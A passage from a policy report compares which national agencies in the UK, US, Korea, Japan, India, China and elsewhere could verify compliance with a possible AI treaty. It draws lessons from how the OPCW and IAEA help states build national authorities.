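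Under Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025, companies must cooperate with the government, which can investigate harmful uses of AI and give advice. The Act contains no penalties, so the government relies on persuasion. Japan's AI safety institute is part of an agency of the industry ministry and works on guidance and test methods. Anthropic signed a cooperation agreement with the institute in October 2025.

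In 2024, Canada gave its institute C$50 million over five years and placed it inside the department for innovation and economic development. A bill that would have created an AI commissioner backed by substantial penalties lapsed in January 2025 when the prime minister suspended Parliament, leaving the institute without a regulator to work with.

A research centre at Nanyang Technological University serves as Singapore's AI safety institute. It is more separate from the government's investment promoters than most, and it has no power over companies. In 2024 Parliament voted to let the cybersecurity regulator oversee major cloud and data-centre providers, but only to keep their services secure and running.

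India announced its institute in January 2025 as a network of universities and other partners under the IndiaAI Mission, which also pays for computing power and Indian models. CERT-In, the government's computer emergency team, holds the legal power. It can demand information from companies and data centres, and refusing is a criminal offence. Since 2022 companies have had six hours to report many kinds of cyber incident, and data centres and cloud providers have had to keep their customers' names for five years. The government wrote these rules to catch hackers, but the customer lists would be very useful to an AI inspectorate for tracing who had rented a large number of chips.

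There is little public evidence that these five institutes regularly see unreleased American models. None of them could have tested Mythos 5.1 at its release, when only American organisations had access.

### China's two faces

The China AI Safety and Development Association represents China at meetings of AI safety institutes, but it cannot order companies to do anything. It appeared in February 2025, around the time of the Paris AI summit, as a coalition of existing organisations, including Tsinghua University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Its members include laboratories that build large models and some of the country's best safety researchers.

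The Cyberspace Administration of China could take the role. Under rules it issued with six other bodies in 2023, a company offering a generative AI service that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm. The authorities can inspect a provider, which has to explain the source, size and type of its training data and how its algorithms work. They can also suspend the service. Other ministries also have relevant powers. The industry ministry oversees telecoms and data centres, and the police enforce cybersecurity law.

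On paper, these are some of the strongest powers any government has over AI companies. But the rules exempt models that a company does not offer to the public, so they would not cover a training run for internal use. Officials have also used the assessments largely to control political content, so the staff who run them may know little about how to judge whether a model can design a virus.

A foreign inspectorate could easily end up talking to the wrong people in China. The association's scientists could discuss test methods but could not open a data centre. The officials who could open one would answer to the Communist Party leadership and might have had no contact with foreign inspectors before. A treaty should require China to name the office that will sign its declarations and receive inspectors. The association could then advise that office.

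### Where skill and power sit

The ratings below are judgements based on the laws and evidence above. They do not cover staff security clearances because most of these bodies do not publish them.

| Body | Compel data | Enter premises | Test models | Distance from promotion | Foreign channel | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK: AISI | No | No | Strong | Fair | Strong | None |
| US: CAISSI | No | No | Good, but underfunded | Weak | Fair | None |
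| US: BIS | Yes, for exports | With a warrant, chemical inspections | Little | Weak | Good on exports | Heavy |
| US: Super Intelligence Force | Not stated | Not stated | None | Weak | Unclear | Not stated |
| South Korea: science ministry | Yes | Yes, on suspicion | Through the institute | Weak | Good | Very small |
| Japan: institute | No | No | Some | Weak | Good | None |
| Canada: institute | No | No | Some | Weak | Good | None |
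| Singapore: institute | No | No | Some | Fair | Good | None |
| India: institute | No | No | Some | Weak | Fair | None |
| India: CERT-In | Yes, on cybersecurity | No | Little | Fair | Good on cybersecurity | Fines or prison |
| China: association | No | No | Strong among members | Weak | Its main job | None |
| China: Cyberspace Administration | Yes | Yes | Some, mainly content | Fair | Limited | Can suspend a service |

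In almost every country, different offices have the testing skill and the legal power. Governments created most of the institutes quickly after the first AI safety summit in 2023, and a minister can set up a research team without new legislation. Governments created the powers in the table to deal with older issues such as smuggling, hacking and censorship, and those powers belong to the offices responsible for these issues.

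A parliament can add a power of entry to a statute, but the distance column may be harder to improve because many of these bodies belong to ministries whose success depends on a growing AI industry. Moving such a body to an independent regulator would take a fight between departments, and the regulator would have to want to take it on.

### Would legal power cost the testers their access?

The obvious remedy is to make the institutes regulators. *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation*, a 2025 opinion article in LabourList, calls AISI "well positioned to become the regulator of choice" because of its technical expertise. A new regulator would have to compete with AISI for the same few specialists and might spend its first two years learning what AISI already knows.

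The objection to giving AISI the role is that it learned what it knows partly because it was not a regulator. Companies give it models with weakened safeguards and discuss their problems with its staff, who help to fix them. If those staff could start a prosecution, a developer would have its lawyers answer their questions and would disclose only what the law required.

American aviation faced this problem in 1975, when the Federal Aviation Administration asked pilots to report their own mistakes so that others could learn from them. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could take away their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which had no power over them, began collecting the reports instead. NASA removes the names before sharing anything, and the system still runs.

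Companies' behaviour can support either side. OpenAI lobbied the White House in 2026 to preserve CAISSI's role. It may have valued good technical advice or preferred a tester that could not stop a release. Analysts told the Wall Street Journal, whose story Hindustan Times carried, that developers might change their release plans if they feared security officials would delay a model.

The best reply to the objection is that voluntary access fails in the cases where a treaty would need it. A developer with something to hide can decline, and a government can ask even a willing developer to wait, as AISI found in September 2026. The EU AI Office both tests and enforces, so it may eventually show whether combining the two makes companies less candid, but a few months of written questions are not enough to tell.

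The objection is also stronger for some kinds of information than for others. A company can report its chip count or the size of a training run on a form, and officials can demand those figures without its goodwill. Finding out why a model behaves strangely takes long conversations with the engineers who trained it. Lawmakers could therefore require companies to report the first kind of information and leave room for cooperation on the second, while giving officials a legal right to test a model if the company stops cooperating.

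### Pairing an institute with a regulator

Some chemical authorities already work this way. British escort teams combine energy department officials with an adviser from Porton Down. In Japan, the industry ministry holds the powers under the chemical weapons law, and a technical agency, NITE, sends staff to the inspections.

For AI, the regulator would collect the returns, serve the notices, seek the warrants and lead the escort team. The institute would check the returns for technical mistakes, send a specialist with the inspectors and run any model tests. One of the two, probably the regulator, would have to be named the national authority so that the inspectorate knew whom to write to.

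The United States could most easily pair BIS with CAISI, because both belong to the Commerce Department and BIS has decades of practice with international inspectors. But both answer to the same secretary, so neither could do much to check the other. South Korea already has its pair and mainly needs larger fines. India could pair its institute with CERT-In. Britain would first have to give somebody new powers. Those powers could be used on Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London, although The Indian Express describes Britain as home to no major AI developer.

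If a testing institute and a regulator share the role, they need a rule about what the institute must report to the regulator. Companies would treat the two as one office if the institute shared everything, but if it shared nothing, it might discover that a model could help someone make a nerve agent and have nobody to act on it. A statute could list the findings that the institute must report, such as a serious danger to life or evidence of an undeclared training run, and protect the rest from use in court. Developers would then know in advance what they risked by being frank.

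Two offices sharing the role can also leave the inspectorate waiting because each assumes the other has replied. CAISSI and the White House had trouble coordinating even though both worked for the same president, according to an official cited by CNA. Offices sharing the role would need a shared database and a deadline for answering each other.

### What the institutes' network does

The institutes already have a network. Ten members founded it in San Francisco in November 2024: Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. China has not joined, and India was not a founder. In late 2025 the members dropped "safety institutes" from the name and called it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which fairly describes its work.

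Its most useful work for an inspectorate is joint testing, in which several institutes run the same test on the same model and compare the results. In the first exercise, on Meta's Llama 3.1, they learned that small differences in how teams set up a test could change the score. Later exercises covered other languages and AI agents. AI testers are still working towards the consistency expected of nuclear inspectors, who should get the same answer when they weigh the same drum of uranium.

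The network has no treaty, no inspectors and no power over companies or its own members. Llama's weights were public, so nobody had to ask a government for access, but membership gives an institute no right to see another country's unreleased models. Nor does it oblige an institute to accept another's results. When the White House asked American companies to hold models back from AISI, the network had no procedure for Britain to invoke.

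A July 2026 article for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, argues for expanding such links. It compares the institutes to the internet, which works through common standards without a central authority, and proposes that they share test methods and describe AI incidents in the same terms. According to the article, such technical cooperation can start while governments are still arguing about treaties.

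Common definitions would help a national authority directly. If California, Korea and the EU defined a serious incident the same way, a developer could fill in one form for all three, and an inspectorate could compare the copies they received. But a federation of equal national institutes works best when all of them want to cooperate. An institute whose government is hiding a model can publish excellent test methods and attend every meeting while leaving that model out of the testing exercise.

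## What help could states without AI expertise receive?

Most governments have no AI testing institute, and many employ nobody who could question a company's account of a training run. An AI treaty would have to help them, as the OPCW helps members that have few chemists or treaty lawyers. The OPCW's methods would be easy to copy, but its members have been slow to pass the required laws even with help, and an AI treaty would also need engineers, who are scarce everywhere.

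### From a model text to a vote

A ministry that has to write a chemical weapons law can start from a model and adapt it to its own courts, penalties and departments. The OPCW (2020) lists a National Legislation Implementation Kit from 2010, in seven languages, and a 2012 version for the initial measures, the minimum laws the OPCW expects of every member.

A state can then send its draft law to the OPCW's Technical Secretariat, whose staff compare each provision with the Chemical Weapons Convention and point out gaps. In the year to July 2024, they reviewed seven drafts from five states, according to the OPCW (2024). The following year, they reviewed drafts and existing laws from six states.

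If written comments are not enough, the Secretariat holds a legislative review forum, in which its staff and the state's officials go through the text together. Five representatives of São Tomé and Príncipe did this online in September 2024. Namibia also had a forum, and both forums ended with an agreement on what to revise.

Governments can also turn to VERTIC, a non-governmental organisation in London that works on treaty verification and national law. In coordination with the OPCW, it drafts laws free of charge, remotely or in the country's capital. VERTIC's *Legislative assistance to implement the CWC* offers three approaches: amending existing laws, passing a separate law on chemical weapons, or passing one law that covers several treaties on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The combined law could suit a small parliament with time for only one bill. VERTIC's *National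 Implementation Measures* recommends that the law enable the state to collect data from industry, host inspections and punish offenders.

Much of this work depends on Norwegian funding. Norway's development agency has paid for a VERTIC project on national laws since December 2024, according to VERTIC's bulletin, Trust & Verify (2025).

A finished draft still needs political support, so the OPCW also invites decision makers to The Hague. In July 2025 it received four people from the Marshall Islands, three of them members of parliament. They discussed their bill with the Secretariat, presented a timetable for adopting it and promised to pursue it at home. At a conference for 23 African states in April 2025, officials practised arguing for such a law in role plays, some of which dealt with prosecuting a chemical weapons offence without such a law.

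### Training officials and pairing offices

The OPCW trains the officials who will apply the law. Its *Update on Events Organised by the Technical Secretariat* (2025) describes a three-day course in Lima in December 2024, where 60 people from 26 Latin American and Caribbean states studied their duties under the treaty and did practical exercises. In Madrid, 28 officials from 16 states compared ways of resolving transfer discrepancies between trading partners. In November 2024, 200 people from 128 states attended the yearly meeting of National Authorities.

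The OPCW also runs the Associate Programme, which takes about nine weeks. The 29 participants in 2024, each from a different country, included chemists and engineers who might later work for a National Authority. Participants spend three weeks at the University of Surrey learning the mass balance, the calculation inspectors use to check a company's accounts, and practising it in a model plant. They then work in pairs at real chemical sites. By 2025 the programme had trained 639 people from 124 states, according to the OPCW's *Progress Made and Review of the Status of Implementation of Article XI* (2025).

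Under the mentoring programme, an experienced National Authority and a less experienced one visit each other. In the year to July 2024, India worked with Kenya, Malaysia with Sri Lanka, Brazil with Mozambique, Britain with Zambia, and the United States with Lebanon. Visits can cover anything from organising the office to receiving inspectors. An official from a middle-income country may give more useful advice than one from a rich country, because she knows how to run an office with little money.

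In 2024 the OPCW held 67 events and other activities that reached about 750 people from at least 44 African states. Rising costs have forced it to change some of its plans, and it depends partly on voluntary contributions from governments.

### What the help has achieved

In 2013, 107 states had laws covering all the initial measures, and by July 2025 the number was 130. The pace is easy to work out:

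- 130 − 107 = 23 more states in 12 years
- 23 ÷ 12 = about 1.9 states a year
- 63 remaining states ÷ 1.9 = about 33 years

At that pace, the last state would finish in about 2058. This is an illustration rather than a forecast, because the remaining states differ from those that have already passed laws.

Progress could speed up because 59 of the 63 states already report having a draft law, according to a sum of the OPCW's regional figures. If half of the 63 passed their laws in the next five years, the pace would be about six a year. But some of these drafts have waited for years, and many of the remaining states have little chemical trade and see no urgency. At an OPCW forum in October 2023, 11 Caribbean states named this as a common obstacle. Budget cuts at the OPCW could slow progress further.

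Help with drafting laws often has some immediate effect. After a workshop in February 2024, three of the eight Portuguese-speaking states that attended sent the OPCW drafts, and two of the nine Pacific states did so after another workshop that March. Of the two states that held review forums, Namibia moved from no reported law in 2024 to some of the initial measures in 2025, and São Tomé sent the OPCW the text of its legislation for the first time.

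Mentoring has a less visible effect on the law. Of the five states mentored in the year to July 2024, Zambia and Sri Lanka already had complete initial measures. Kenya, Mozambique and Lebanon did not, and all three were in the same legal category a year later. A year is a short time for a parliament to pass legislation, and the mentors may have improved things the OPCW's table does not measure, such as the quality of declarations.

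The rise since 2013 is not all due to assistance. Some states would have passed laws anyway, particularly because UN Security Council resolution 1540 of 2004 separately requires every country to have laws against spreading weapons of mass destruction. Governments that ask for help are also more likely to want a law already. Better reporting also accounts for part of the rise. The OPCW upgraded Samoa and the Philippines in 2025 after reviewing what they had sent, and it partly credits Samoa's upgrade to better communication with Pacific states.

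The OPCW's published figures mostly count events, participants and drafts, so they cannot be used to separate these causes. For its programmes on peaceful chemistry, including the Associate Programme, the OPCW also collects feedback and follows participants' careers. This can show whether people found a course useful, but not whether their country's National Authority would have been weaker without it.

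In *Promoting national implementation of the Chemical Weapons Convention*, Walsh, Renaudin and colleagues (2025) call for longer-lasting help tailored to each country. Three of the four writers work for VERTIC, which provides such help, but the large number of unfinished drafts supports their recommendation.

Even a state with a complete law needs enough people to enforce it. Spain has such a law, and its police made arrests in October 2024 and February 2025 over an alleged scheme to ship chemicals, including a chemical weapons precursor, to Russia. According to Trust & Verify, the company involved allegedly hid the buyer behind intermediaries in other countries, and at least nine Spanish agencies worked on the case. A state with three officials for the whole treaty could not handle such a case.

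### How the IAEA builds up national offices

The IAEA puts more of its effort into the national authority itself. If a government asks, the agency sends a team to review that government's laws, staffing and nuclear material accounts. It also trains young professionals from developing countries for several months at a time.

In 2020 the agency began a more intensive programme called COMPASS. The first participants were Guatemala, Jordan, Malaysia, Rwanda, Saudi Arabia, Turkey and Uzbekistan, and the agency agreed a plan with each for about two years. The plans could include legal advice, training, software and equipment. Individual governments help as well. In February 2025, for example, Britain paid for a VERTIC researcher to go to Guinea to support an American workshop on safeguards.

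The IAEA also asks less of states with very little nuclear material. They can sign a small quantities protocol, which suspends most of the usual rules. The original version left the agency with almost no way to check that a state still qualified, so the IAEA's board tightened the text in 2005. Under the new version, a state must report its nuclear material and accept inspections, and it no longer qualifies once it decides to build a nuclear facility.

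But each state had to agree to the change separately. Saudi Arabia kept the old version while it was building its first research reactor, and gave it up only at the end of 2024.

An AI treaty could copy the newer version from the start. A country without a large data centre would send one short report a year, and its full duties would begin when it approved the building of such a centre. Building a large data centre can take about two years, roughly the length of a COMPASS plan, so the help would need to start when a company applied for permission to build.

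### Which states would need help with AI

Few countries have a frontier developer, but many have data centres where a foreign company could train a model. Their governments would be responsible for declaring that training. Most could currently find out how much electricity a site uses, but not what its chips are doing.

Australia is one of the better-prepared host countries. It has 160 data centres and 90 more in development, according to the Lowy Institute's *AI needs trust*, published in September 2026. The Australian Safeguards and Non-Proliferation Office, which handles the country's nuclear and chemical treaty obligations, has long experience of inspections. Australia also announced an AI safety institute in December 2025, with A$29.9 million over four years, and Anthropic has agreed to evaluate models jointly with it. But the institute is only advisory, has no mandate for verification,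 and has no link to the safeguards office. Australia therefore has people who understand inspections and people who understand models, but no office responsible for answering an inspectorate's questions, such as what is being trained at a data centre near Sydney.

Malaysia has become a major location for data centres, especially in the state of Johor. In 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives to train a model on about 300 rented servers with Nvidia chips. The trade ministry said it was looking into the matter. A month later Malaysia began to require a permit, and 30 days' notice, for anyone sending high-performance American AI chips out of the country. The rule helps officials trace those shipments, but it doesn't help them find out who is using the chips in Malaysia's data centres.

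In Ireland, data centres used 22 percent of metered electricity in 2024. EU rules require data centres above 500 kilowatts to report their energy use and the power of their computing equipment. Irish officials could use these figures to make a rough estimate of how many AI chips a site could hold. At 1.5 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, a site drawing 100 megawatts could hold up to about 67,000. But officials could not tell from the energy reports whether the site holds AI chips or ordinary servers, or who its customers are.

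The United Arab Emirates plans one of the world's largest AI campuses, in Abu Dhabi, with American companies as partners. Its government has the money to hire specialists and close ties to G42, the local company behind the project. It could probably learn a great deal about the site by asking, but other states would want to know whether it would report something that embarrassed its business partner, and more training would not solve that problem.

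Kenya would need much more basic help. In 2024 Microsoft and G42 announced plans for a data centre there that would run on geothermal power. Kenya belongs to the international network of AI institutes, and it signed the leaders' call of September 2026. But in July 2025, 28 years after joining the chemical treaty, it still had no reported law to implement it. The power plant's operator would know when a large data centre began to use electricity, but Kenya would need a law before an official could demand the customer list.

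### Where the engineers could come from

Several countries could share a team of evaluators. Australia's AI institute costs about A$7.5 million a year. If 12 small states split a similar cost, each would pay about A$620,000, and the team would see enough data centres to stay in practice. Six small Caribbean states already share a civil aviation regulator. VERTIC has used Norwegian money to set up regional hubs for nuclear disarmament verification in Africa, Central Asia and Latin America. The hubs hold courses and publish research but do not inspect anything, so they are a better precedent for training than for evaluation.

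A shared AI team would need legal powers in every member country. Each government would have to let team members from other countries read company data, and the governments would have to agree on whose data centre the team visits first.

Borrowing experts would be quicker. Britain or South Korea could send two engineers to Nairobi for a year to help write a reporting form and prepare for the first inspection. Much of their knowledge would leave with them unless local staff had worked beside them throughout. An American official on loan to Malaysia could also face a conflict of interest if inspectors visited an American company's data centre.

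The inspectorate's own staff could do the work for a state that asked them to. They would know the forms and the equipment, and a small country might need only one official, to sign the declarations and use the legal powers. But the inspectorate would then be checking figures its own staff had prepared, and inspectors might go easy on a colleague's work. Keeping advisers separate from inspectors, and barring anyone who had helped a country from inspecting it for several years afterwards, could reduce this problem but might not remove it.

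Model laws would be the cheapest form of help. A short AI law could require companies to give notice before building a large data centre, keep records of their biggest customers and admit inspectors. It would also need penalties and protection for trade secrets. VERTIC's option of amending existing laws may work best, because a government could add some of these duties to building permits or electricity licences. Where the existing statute allows it, a minister could do that by regulation, without waiting for parliament. The 59 chemical drafts are a reason not to spend most of the money on drafting.

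Another option is to tie help to chips or models. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department approved sales of tens of thousands of advanced Nvidia chips to G42 and to Humain, a Saudi company, on condition that they meet security and reporting requirements. A treaty could use the same incentive by giving countries with a working national authority easier access to chips. Governments that have ignored a chemical treaty for decades might quickly pass a law if a data centre worth billions depended on it.

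But these conditions primarily serve the exporting state. A company that reports to the US government to keep its licence may tell American officials more about a site in Abu Dhabi than it tells the inspectorate. The treaty would have to require that the host country and the inspectorate receive the same information as the exporting state. It would also need common rules for withholding chips, or the exporting state could punish a country over an unrelated dispute and cite verification as the reason.

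Most host countries could sensibly start with a short law, a few local officials and a regional team to call on. Borrowed experts could do the work that the local officials were still learning to do. The officials' training could follow the Associate Programme, with a few weeks of theory and then practice in a working data centre, where they would try to account for the chips' time using the operator's logs.

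### What is on offer now

Governments and the UN already offer many countries help with AI, but mostly with using it. In July 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted China's resolution on building AI capacity. China followed it with an action plan that promised training for developing countries. UN Secretary-General António Guterres has called for a voluntary global fund of $3 billion for skills, data and computing power. None of this is specifically for inspections, though a country that trains more engineers will find it easier to staff a national authority.

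The leaders' call of September 2026 comes closer, since its signatories want every region to have access to trusted evaluation, but they did not attach a budget or name who would provide the evaluation.

The network of AI institutes gives smaller members such as Kenya practice through joint tests. That would help prepare them to check a developer's safety results, but would be less useful for counting chips or reading a data centre's logs. Countries without an institute are outside the network.

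Among individual governments, Britain has made the most relevant offer by opening its AI Security Institute's expertise to other countries. It also helps fund an £80 million programme, announced in 2023, that supports AI for development, mainly in Africa. The United States has a programme to export American chips, models and software as a package, which would give buyers AI systems but not an independent way to check them.

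Australia could help with verification itself. The Lowy Institute article proposes a research programme run jointly by the safeguards office and the AI institute, with voluntary trials in working data centres. The research would include power monitoring, and other host countries could use any method that works in Australian data centres. But there is little public sign that any government yet trains foreign officials to declare AI activities or host AI inspectors.

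### Would the help make states dependent?

The leading AI states have most of the engineers, chips and models, so much of the help would come from them. A country trained only by American experts might look for the problems that worry the US government, such as Chinese companies renting chips in Malaysia, and pay less attention to American companies doing the same. Chinese help could skew its priorities the other way.

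Help can also stop suddenly. If Kenya's national authority had been using Anthropic's Fable 5 as its main tool for searching a data centre's logs, it would have lost access for 18 days when the US government barred foreigners from the model in June 2026. A donor could also cut off access deliberately during an inspection it disliked.

These risks are serious, but a government with no help would depend on the data-centre operator, which knows what its chips are doing and has a stake in what the government concludes. The practical question is how to avoid relying on one donor. The chemical mentoring programme is an encouraging example, because India advised Kenya and Brazil advised Mozambique.

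Countries without a frontier developer could provide much of the help. The Lowy Institute article argues that these countries have no company to favour and no leading AI programme that could benefit from a rival's secrets. It concedes that Beijing would not see Australia, an American ally, as neutral. Australia's expertise also depends partly on an American company, Anthropic, which has agreed to evaluate models with it. A team with members from Australia, Brazil, Kenya and Malaysia would be harder to dismiss as anyone's agent than a team from any one of those countries.

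Money could go through the inspectorate's regular budget so that no donor chose which countries received help, although such a budget can fall short when its largest contributor pays late, as the OPCW's did in 2026. Each national authority could also keep its own copies of its data and use software that it can run without a foreign supplier's permission. Its officials would need to know enough to notice when an adviser's explanation did not match a facility's electricity bill, but they would not need to be able to build a frontier model.
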